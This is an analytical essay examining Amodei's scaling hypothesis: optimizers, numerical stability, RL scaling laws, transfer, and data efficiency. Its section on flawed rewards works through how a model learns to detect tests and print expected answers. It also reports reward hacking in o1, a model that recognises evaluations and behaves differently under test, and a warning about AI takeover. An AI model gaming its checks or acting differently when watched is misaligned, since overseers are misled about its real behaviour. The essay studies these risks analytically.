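Developers of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* by tuning AdamW and ten other optimizers equally carefully. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, and measured how much data each optimizer needed to reach a given loss.

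None of the rival optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, work on whole matrices of parameters, and their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times in the largest. They can also take up to 10% more computation per step, which would cancel most of a 1.1-times speedup. At 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for the one trained with AdamW.

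Many of the earlier studies had taken the settings for their baseline, AdamW, from GPT-3. Changing only the step size made training of a small model up to twice as fast, a larger speedup than any of the new optimizers gave.

These results don't show whether Muon was worth using for Kimi K2. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW, but they assumed Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on nearly 500 tokens per active parameter. The advantage of table-based optimizers grew with the amount of data, although others overtook Muon at high ratios. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW. Training another Kimi K2 with AdamW would answer the question, but it would require a second full training run.

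This advantage shrinks with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer became more valuable with scale. The shrinking advantage fits Amodei's view fairly well. Once Adam had made training reasonably well conditioned, years of work on better optimizers produced only a modest further gain.

### Plateaus that disappear

Amodei gave Fridman no examples of the numerical problems that had made models seem to level off, but the two-parameter loss shows how this could happen. If training starts at x = y = 1 with a step size of 0.01, the first step takes y to zero and cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49. Each later step cuts the loss by only 2%, because x moves slowly towards the minimum. On a graph, training seems to have finished after the first step, when x has covered only 1% of the distance.

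This apparent plateau would end eventually. Wortsman and colleagues found a more persistent kind, which involves ε, a small constant in Adam's formula. Its usual value is 10⁻⁸, which is negligible as long as gradients are much larger. But gradients shrank as models and step sizes grew, and in the largest model at the highest step size they had fallen to about the size of ε. When the gradient equals ε, the update is half of what it would be without ε. When the gradient is a tenth of ε, the update falls to 9%, and the parameters barely move even though the model could still improve. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

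This is very close to what Amodei described, and changing a default setting fixed it. However, it happened at a step size of 0.3, about 2,000 times the peak step size that K2-Horizon's team used for its largest model. It shows that a false plateau is possible, but not that one ever delayed a leading developer.

The example also bears on the objection that people recognise an obstacle only after removing it. A developer who suspects a numerical problem can measure the gradients, the updates and the attention scores. If the updates have collapsed while the gradients still carry information, the plateau is false, and the developer can know this before finding a fix. In the successful forecast for the 4.8-billion-parameter model, researchers identified the obstacle before the run even started. So "blocked compute" can be a testable idea, at least where researchers already know the mechanism,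 as they did with exploding attention scores from an earlier large vision model. K2-Horizon's engineers got almost no warning of loss spikes, whose causes researchers still dispute.

### Does the list concede what it denies?

Every remedy in this section was once a new method. A company can buy compute and data, but it gets numerical stability only by using methods that produce it, so stability is a result rather than an ingredient. Two of the seven items on Amodei's 2026 list are results of this kind, and almost any improvement in optimization could go under them. A critic can fairly repeat the relabelling objection here, that Amodei has let cleverness back in under another name. Such methods are also still needed, since larger models are more sensitive to the step size and new designs bring new instabilities.

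Amodei's best answer is that stability is a threshold. Compute is wasted until a run reaches it, but more ingenuity after that helps little, as the optimizer comparison suggests. Developers also seldom depend on one invention. They can control attention scores by normalizing queries and keys or by shrinking the parameters behind them, and they can recover from spikes by rewinding the run. K2-Horizon's team trained a competitive model in 2026 with a modestly updated 2014 optimizer, and dealt with many of its failures by trying again. None of these remedies relies on knowledge of language, Go or protein structure, so they are not the kind of cleverness that Sutton's essay warns against.

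Diagnosing instability is also becoming routine. In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), AI agents watch a training run and change the optimizer as it goes. One agent traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to a single part of an image-generating model and limited the size of the gradients there, which stopped the spikes from holding back the rest of the network. If software can find and fix such problems, it is more plausible that enough compute and attention will fairly reliably produce stability.

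The threshold answer is convincing about optimizers since Adam, but it doesn't justify the statement that new methods don't matter very much. Without Adam, normalization and residual connections, or something equally good, most of the extra compute of the past decade would have been wasted. Amodei does concede in his list that a few methods are indispensable. He can still argue that improving them further matters little, but that depends on whether the advantage of AdamW's rivals, which Wen and colleagues found to shrink as models grew to 1.2 billion parameters, stays small in much larger models. If carefully tuned rivals are still worth only about 1.1 times the compute at 100 billion parameters, Amodei is right about this part of the field. If their advantage starts to grow again at that size, conditioning is still limiting the largest models, and better methods for it would be very valuable.

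## Whether reinforcement learning is an objective that scales

A stable training run keeps improving whatever its objective measures, so the objective has to be worth improving on for a very long time. Amodei's two examples are next-token prediction and RL. In February 2026 he told Patel that RL now shows "the same scaling" as pretraining across a wide variety of tasks. This is a bold claim, because developers have trained language models with large amounts of RL only since about 2024, and they publish much less about it than they once did about pretraining.

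### What an objective needs

An objective scales if it keeps giving the model something to learn, needs little human work per example, and is hard to satisfy by cheating. Next-token prediction does well on all three. Nobody has to label the text, and harder passages remain after a model has learned the easy ones. Amodei gave Patel the example of a story in which Mary leaves an item in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To predict what Mary thinks, a model has to keep track of what she knows.

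Cheating is hard because the loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. The loss is 0.76 if the model gives "tea" 90%, and 0.69 if it gives each word 50%. The main exception is the programming error described earlier, which leaks the next token to the model, but developers can fix it.

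RL meets the same conditions less easily. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a problem and a checker grades each one. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If every answer gets the same grade, the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 answers per problem and a 50% success rate, nearly every problem gets mixed grades. With a success rate of 1% or 99%, only about 15% of problems do. So someone has to keep supplying problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current model.

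This also explains why RL needs pretraining first. Amodei said in 2023 that a model's chance of getting a sum right may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it reliably succeeds. Next-token prediction rewards each improvement. When the chance of success is one in a million, RL with 16 attempts per problem would take about 62,500 problems to produce a first correct answer.

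Next-token prediction has a weakness of its own, which Amodei raised in the same interview. To program at a high level, a model has to get a few rare tokens right, but the least predictable tokens dominate the loss. Suppose whether a 1,000-token program works depends on one token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%. Raising that probability to 100% lowers the average loss by only 0.0007. Lowering the loss on each of 100 comment tokens by 0.05 reduces the average seven times as much, but doesn't make the program any more likely to work.

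Amodei didn't expect this to stop progress, but he said that if it did, he would have to try some kind of RL. An RL reward for working code depends directly on the one token that matters, so the two objectives complement each other rather well.

### From a straight line to an S-curve

The first well-known evidence that RL scales for language models came from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, against the compute used for RL. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy rose in a similar way when o1 had longer to think before answering. The finished model averaged 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

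Amodei was referring to results like these in February 2026 when he said that other companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the same on many other tasks, though he gave no figures. But OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis, and OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

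A straight line can't continue forever here, because no exam score exceeds 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute. R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

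The middle of this curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The table compares the curve for B = 1 with a line that matches it from about a third of C_mid to about three times C_mid.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of possible gain on the S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 91% | 102% |
| 100 | 99% | 154% |

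Within the matched range, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, which would be hard to notice on a 15-question exam like AIME. Log-linear plots are therefore good evidence of steady gains over the range they cover, but they can't reliably show whether those gains will continue.

The formula gives Amodei's comparison some mathematical basis. Well above C_mid, the remaining distance to the ceiling is roughly (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B, which has the same form as the removable loss in pretraining. But B was about 2 for Khatri and colleagues' final method, while Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for pretraining was 0.05. Success rates and losses are different quantities, so the two exponents aren't strictly comparable. Still, with B = 2, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain with nine times the compute, so RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems seems to improve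 performance quickly and then level off.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the model's performance on held-out problems up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also tested which design choices raise the ceiling on performance and which only help the model reach it sooner.

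| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More exact arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer formula for the RL loss (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| Room for longer answers, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each batch | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling; passed the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
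| Generating answers continuously while training | Mostly speed |
| Different ways of normalizing rewards | Little difference |

Several of these are on Amodei's list. Model size, longer answers and bigger batches are all ways to use compute. More exact arithmetic is a numerical remedy similar to those in the previous section. It helps because the software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and rounding errors in the last layer widen the difference. The loss formula is harder to place on the list because it's simply a better method.

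The loss formula mattered less in a second set of experiments, which started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. With the older DAPO loss, for example, B was 1.77 instead of 2.01, so going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain would require multiplying compute by 12 instead of nine. Several choices apparently fix overlapping problems, as Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining. The more exact arithmetic also made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place, but it helped again on the larger one.

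These results are fairly favorable to Amodei's hypothesis, but they also suggest that companies should choose a training recipe carefully before scaling it. Several published recipes levelled off below the team's own, and some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot. A company that only added compute to such a recipe would reach a lower ceiling. The team's own recipe carefully combined existing methods and introduced no new ones.

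The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so the ceiling could change if either did. The team trained repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues showed that pretraining also reaches a limit when it repeats its text. Amodei could fairly say that an RL run with a ceiling has run short of other ingredients.

### Ord's objection to the cost

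In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's plots by comparing their slopes. Using a hundred times as much compute for thinking raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's.

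Ord argued that these gains had been practical only because RL started with almost no compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute, and he thought the period when RL could be scaled up without adding much to total compute was nearly over.

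Ord had suggested a reason in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks, before it gets a single grade, and a pass or fail carries at most one bit. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. Ord concedes that some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether a program works is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

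Low information doesn't by itself explain a shallow slope, though. If RL always needed 10,000 times the compute to learn the same thing, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis but would be just as steep. The slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as it goes on, which could happen if the model's answers keep getting longer. For example, if the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then yields only ten times as many graded attempts, which halves the slope.

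Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate relies on very little data and that better methods may have made the slope steeper since o1 and o3. It points out that, in a comparison at much smaller scale, Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common older method. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

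The available exponents differ widely. If the scores in OpenAI's chart followed the S-curve with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, B would be about 0.33, a sixth of the value in Khatri and colleagues' final runs. The models, problems and methods were all different, so neither value necessarily holds in other settings.

Progress since Ord's essay counts against his forecast, but his slopes may still be right. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 is hard to reconcile with RL being near its effective limit. But if better methods and more varied tasks produced much of the improvement, compute alone did not overcome the problem he identified. Growth in RL compute must also slow eventually. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expects it to fall to the growth rate of total training compute, about fourfold a year. At o1's slope,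 this would raise scores on an exam like AIME by roughly 10 percentage points a year.

### Scaling laws from 2026

In 2026 several teams measured RL more carefully. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), about one of its models, reports that performance rose log-linearly with RL steps on the training problems and improved smoothly on problems the model had not seen. This supports Amodei's account, but Meta doesn't give enough detail for others to fit a curve.

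*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how RL depends on the pretraining before it. The team used chess because it needs little compute and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution. The team fitted straight lines to the results because most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling.

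A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also raised the score by an amount roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. RL therefore works better on a well-pretrained model, which fits Amodei's view that the ingredients depend on each other. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on mathematical text, also improved faster with RL after longer pretraining.

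Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the straight line with the S-curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. Over those first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

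These tests extrapolate over a far narrower range than the best ones for pretraining. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with up to 10,000 times less compute. Khatri's and Cheng's teams forecast over only a doubling or tripling of compute. An RL curve that holds over such a short range could easily bend soon afterwards.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), but on agents trained from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The raw game score was hard to extrapolate, because designers choose point values for their own reasons and a small gain in skill can produce a large jump in points. The team instead had every agent play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner. They used these results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to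 rank chess players.

The ratings rose steadily with compute. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase added 241 points, enough for the stronger agent to beat the weaker one on about 80% of levels. Forecasts for runs with 100 times the compute used to fit the line were about 80 points too high in both games, or 11 percentage points in the win rate. That is respectable accuracy over such a range, but errors in this direction would be expected if the line were starting to flatten. The large Craftax run set a record of 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published agent, but it used about 34 times as much game experience.

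Craftax also produced an exception. At one budget a larger model beat a smaller one, at three times that budget the smaller one won, and at ten times the larger one was ahead again. The researchers think the agents first learned to fight monsters, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon for more points. The new skill replaced the old one and didn't need a bigger network, so the smaller model benefited from playing more. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers every RL environment.

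Amodei can reply that his claim was about language models, which start with a lot of knowledge and train on many tasks. The evidence so far supports his claim that RL gives steady gains from more compute in many settings. But "the same scaling" is too strong, because the curves depend heavily on the reward, the tasks and the starting model, and outsiders have tested them over only a small range.

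### From checkable tasks to everything else

A steady gain on mathematics is much more valuable if it carries over to other work. Amodei thinks it will, because he sees RL repeating the history of pretraining. Developers first applied RL to mathematics contests, then to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects this breadth to produce generalization, as he says broader text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Some developers are following this plan. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes an August 2026 announcement in which Meta described a new model with much more RL on code and a greater variety of training environments.

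Patel asked why companies build separate practice environments for things like Slack if their models can learn new skills on the job. The existence of these environments doesn't settle whether training on one helps with another, just as pretraining on individual documents doesn't mean a model can only repeat them. A developer could test this by training models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with the same total compute, then evaluating each model on kinds of software it had never used. If Amodei is right, the scores should rise with the number of environments.

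Cheng and colleagues ran a smaller test of transfer. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every other task. Two kinds of training problem are too few for a fair test of broad training, but the results show that success in the training subject doesn't guarantee success outside it.

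Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each approach. On 240 questions, the base Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question in equal-sized samples of answers, and the model trained on mathematics used 2.66. The model improves on a new task if the approaches it now uses most also suit that task, and gets worse if the task needs an approach that training has made rare. This can happen even when the model learns nothing new from RL.

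RL can also widen what a model does. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that never appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On mathematics, that share more often fell. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess. On hard puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had almost never appeared before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

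Most of this is transfer from one checkable task to another. It is harder to know whether RL on mathematics and code also helps with tasks that nobody can easily grade. Amodei told Patel that such tasks, like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel, were his one bit of fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods. Patel thought this suggested a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei answered that he was almost sure of success because Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

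He gave no measurements, and there is little public evidence. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, people preferred the answers of o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o's by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Today's models are far better at most things, but in *TASTE*, the 2026 test of judgement about research proposals, Anthropic's Fable 5 still agreed with experienced researchers noticeably less often than the researchers agreed with each other. Neither result isolates the effect of RL, since the models also differ in their pretraining and in how much human feedback they received.

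Ord predicted in 2025 that more RL would make models narrower. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but learning one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out to have many abilities that their developers had not aimed for. Ord expected fewer such surprises as companies moved from pretraining to RL. Amodei would fairly reply that the Atari agents lacked both pretraining and a broad mixture of tasks.

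A more direct test would give several copies of one pretrained model different amounts of RL, all of it on checkable tasks. Experts would then rate the copies' plans, essays and research ideas without knowing which copy produced which. If the ratings rose along with the mathematics scores, Amodei's claim would be much better supported. If the ratings stayed flat, companies would have to train directly on uncheckable tasks and find some way to reward good work on them.

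### When the reward is wrong

When work can't be checked automatically, the reward usually comes from people or another model judging it. Even for checkable work, a pass or fail may give too little guidance. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) contrasts rewards based only on the final result, which take little compute but give weak guidance, with models that grade each step of the reasoning, which give more guidance but take more compute. The model being trained can also learn to exploit the grading model's mistakes.

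A flaw in the reward can matter more the longer training continues. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a coding problem 99% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. The other 1% of the time, it writes code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. This code always passes. Assume that each unit of training multiplies the weight of each approach by e^r, where r is its average reward, and that honest attempts keep succeeding 10% of the time.

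| Units of training | Attempts that cheat | Average reward | Problems honestly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.11 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.53 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

The reward rises along a smooth S-curve while the model becomes almost useless, so anyone who looked only at the reward would conclude that RL was scaling well. Making the cheat a hundred times rarer at the start would delay this by only about five units. In real training, the honest approach improves too, and developers can catch an obvious cheat and fix the tests. But a model that makes more attempts is more likely to find a cheat that nobody has thought of.

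This happens in practice. OpenAI reported "interesting instances of reward hacking", the usual name for gaming a reward, in its safety tests of o1 in 2024. Meta's Muse Spark shows how strongly a reward can shape behaviour. Meta subtracted a penalty for long thinking from the model's reward. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then abruptly switched to much shorter reasoning, and later began to lengthen it again. Meta wanted shorter answers, but an unintended incentive of the same size could presumably have changed the model just as much.

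Testing models for bad behaviour is also getting harder. In 2026 Apollo Research, an outside group, tested a version of Muse Spark shortly before its launch and found that it recognized evaluations more often than any other model the group had observed. It often identified a situation as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of tests, none of them about dangerous abilities. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass a check for reward hacking and still cheat in ordinary use.

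Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a much larger danger in this. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

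Christiano's forecast of a takeover requires several steps beyond cheating on a coding test. Models would have to cheat in pursuit of much larger goals, become capable enough to succeed, and avoid detection by the people and software monitoring them. But the warning is stronger if Amodei is right about scaling, because flaws in a reward become more dangerous as models get better at earning it. If RL stopped working at a modest level of capability, a flawed reward would only make a program annoying to use.

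Amodei's 2023 requirement that the objective reward the right thing is therefore better than his 2026 requirement that it scale, because a model that games its reward may keep scoring higher as training scales up. The 2023 wording also makes cleverness matter more, since somebody has to design a reward that stays accurate while a capable model searches for its flaws.

To test whether the reward is reliable, developers could have experts examine a random sample of the answers that earned full reward at regular points in a long RL run, without telling them what the automatic grader decided. If the share of genuine successes stays level as compute grows, the reward is still reliable. If it falls, more RL is making the model better at passing the grader than at doing the work, and the company should fix the reward before it buys more compute.

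## Whether the listed ingredients are enough

Even a perfect reward improves a model only at things it can learn through training. The boldest reading of Amodei's hypothesis is that the listed ingredients are sufficient: with more of them, a model will learn to do nearly everything the best people can do. People often confuse this claim with two much weaker ones, that AI can't progress without the ingredients and that the ingredients explain its progress so far.

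Amodei is firm that the ingredients are necessary. In 2023 he told Patel that training achieves nothing if the objective isn't rich or rewards the wrong thing, and in 2026 he said that the need for data is real. He also said in 2026 that he hadn't seen very much that was out of line with his hypothesis. That claim is harder to accept, because his own estimate of yearly efficiency gains implies that better methods account for about half of the recent growth in effective compute.

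In 2019 Amodei put the chance that the listed ingredients are enough at 50%. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% sure of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces as people. He left 5% for disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and 5% for tasks whose results are hard to check. Later in the same conversation he put the ten-year forecast at 95% or 99%, so his figures are rough. He also had a hunch, which he called 50/50, that it would take one to three years.

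The 90%, however, covers every route to such an AI, including one that depends on a new invention, so it is not the probability that the list is sufficient. When discussing existing methods alone, Amodei said that they "may just be enough", that he didn't know for sure, and that there might be gaps.

The ingredients could also explain all past progress and still not be enough. Suppose every improvement since 2012 came from compute and data, but most jobs require a worker to keep learning for months. More compute and data would then produce models that start each job knowing more but never get better at it.

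### How much text a person needs

People learn from far less text than models do. In 2023 Amodei guessed that a person comes across hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions or trillions. The gap has grown since. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times a person's total if that total is 300 million words.

A better way of learning is a more likely explanation for this than the sheer size of the human brain. Amodei put the models of 2023 at a hundredth to a thousandth of the brain's size, counting each synapse as a parameter. But the corrected Chinchilla formula, which describes Transformers trained in the standard way, predicts a loss of 3.47 for a model of unlimited size trained on 300 million tokens. A model with only 1 billion parameters does better, at 2.53, if it trains on 20 billion tokens. If the formula held for brains,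 no brain could be big enough to make up for so little text. Kim and colleagues showed that better methods can make a fixed dataset go only about five times as far.

The gap in compute is much smaller. Patel mentioned estimates of 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4 and 10¹⁴ for the brain. The brain figure must be in operations per second. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in 20 years, about 1/160 of the number used to train GPT-4. So the brain seems to do far more computation for each word it receives, though much of this goes into seeing and moving.

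Amodei suggested that the missing data might be images, which make up most of the roughly 10¹⁴ bits that he thought reach the brain. A trillion tokens at 16 bits each is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so by this measure a person gets more data than many models. But people born blind learn to speak and reason well, so images can't be the main explanation.

Amodei's answer in 2023, to keep scaling, works well enough for English prose or computer code, but it doesn't help with a disease that has 200 recorded patients or with the preferences of a single employer.

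### Between evolution and a lifetime

By 2026 Amodei had a fuller reply. A language model starts from random parameters, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, so comparing pretraining with childhood ignores what evolution contributed. He places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and a person's learning on the spot. He places a model's learning from its context, the text in front of it, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

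The size of the human genome gives one way to test this. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most 2 bits, for a total of at most 750 megabytes. Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up almost 3,000 times as much space. People therefore can't inherit anything like the contents of a trained model that large, and there has been little time for them to evolve to handle text, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. A genome can hold a plan for wiring the brain, a set of things to find rewarding, and rules for changing connections with experience. In machine learning, these would be an architecture, an objective and a learning algorithm.

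Amodei is therefore right that the comparison with childhood is unfair, but his reply suggests that evolution mainly contributed good methods. He could answer that evolution found them by trying out an enormous number of brains, which resembles using compute to run a search. That would support Sutskever's 2017 view that enough hardware lets researchers find the right ideas, but it wouldn't show that the ideas are unimportant.

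If the reply is right that pretraining does for a model roughly what evolution did for people, a trained model should pick up something new from about as little experience as a person needs. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting a model in unfamiliar environments and comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

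MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's chart compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. This weakens the comparison with those models more than the comparison with people, who can also remember their recent reasoning. The result is good evidence for Amodei's reply, at least for learning that happens within a single game.

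### Learning on the job

Most people keep improving at a job for months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so the model loses what it learned on the job when the text leaves its context. The ability to keep learning is called continual learning, and Patel returned to it several times in 2026.

Patel's example was his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. Amodei thought that once models could use a computer reliably, a good enough one could do the job by looking at earlier interviews, reading reactions on Twitter, questioning the staff and studying past edits. (Models have improved at using computers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, against 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.) Patel replied that computer use wasn't the real obstacle. Models did a seven-out-of-ten job of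 picking the best clips from a transcript, which involves only text, but he couldn't coach them to get better as he could an employee.

Amodei then turned to programming, saying that people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei thought this supported his view, since the model had learned by reading what might take a new employee six months. They are both right about programming, but the argument extends only to jobs in which somebody has written down what a newcomer needs to know. An editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long, for example, is probably not written down.

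Longer contexts might cover part of the difference. Amodei estimated that a million tokens amounts to days or weeks of human reading. A worker reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 15 million words in six months. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem, mainly one of memory. The problem is big, since by Merrill and colleagues' figures each attention layer would need more than 200 GiB for a text of 15 million tokens. Patel added that context lengths had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that users noticed models getting worse with very long contexts. Amodei answered that models may get worse in this way when a developer trains them on short contexts and then offers long ones.

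Recurrent layers, or notes the model writes for itself, would use much less memory. But these are changes of method, and neither of Amodei's lists has an item for memory after training.

Patel thought that closing the continual learning gap might reveal another, since few people had talked about this one until models that were expert in many subjects proved less useful than expected. Amodei drew the opposite lesson, because supposed barriers such as meaning and reasoning had kept "dissolving within the big blob of compute". He expected AI companies to earn trillions of dollars even without continual learning, and saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But he conceded that some barriers are real and that continual learning might be one of them. If it is, and solving it takes a new method, his list was incomplete.

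Results since February support Amodei on programming. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which would be surprising if unfamiliarity with the code held the models back much. Astra's quick learning in ARC-AGI-3 is also encouraging. But neither result measures whether a model improves over months of feedback, which was Patel's question.

### The record to December 2026

In other respects, the year's results strongly supported people who had expected a lot from scaling. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.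 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

Progress on open problems was even more surprising. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had estimated a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between finding known answers and having a new insight.

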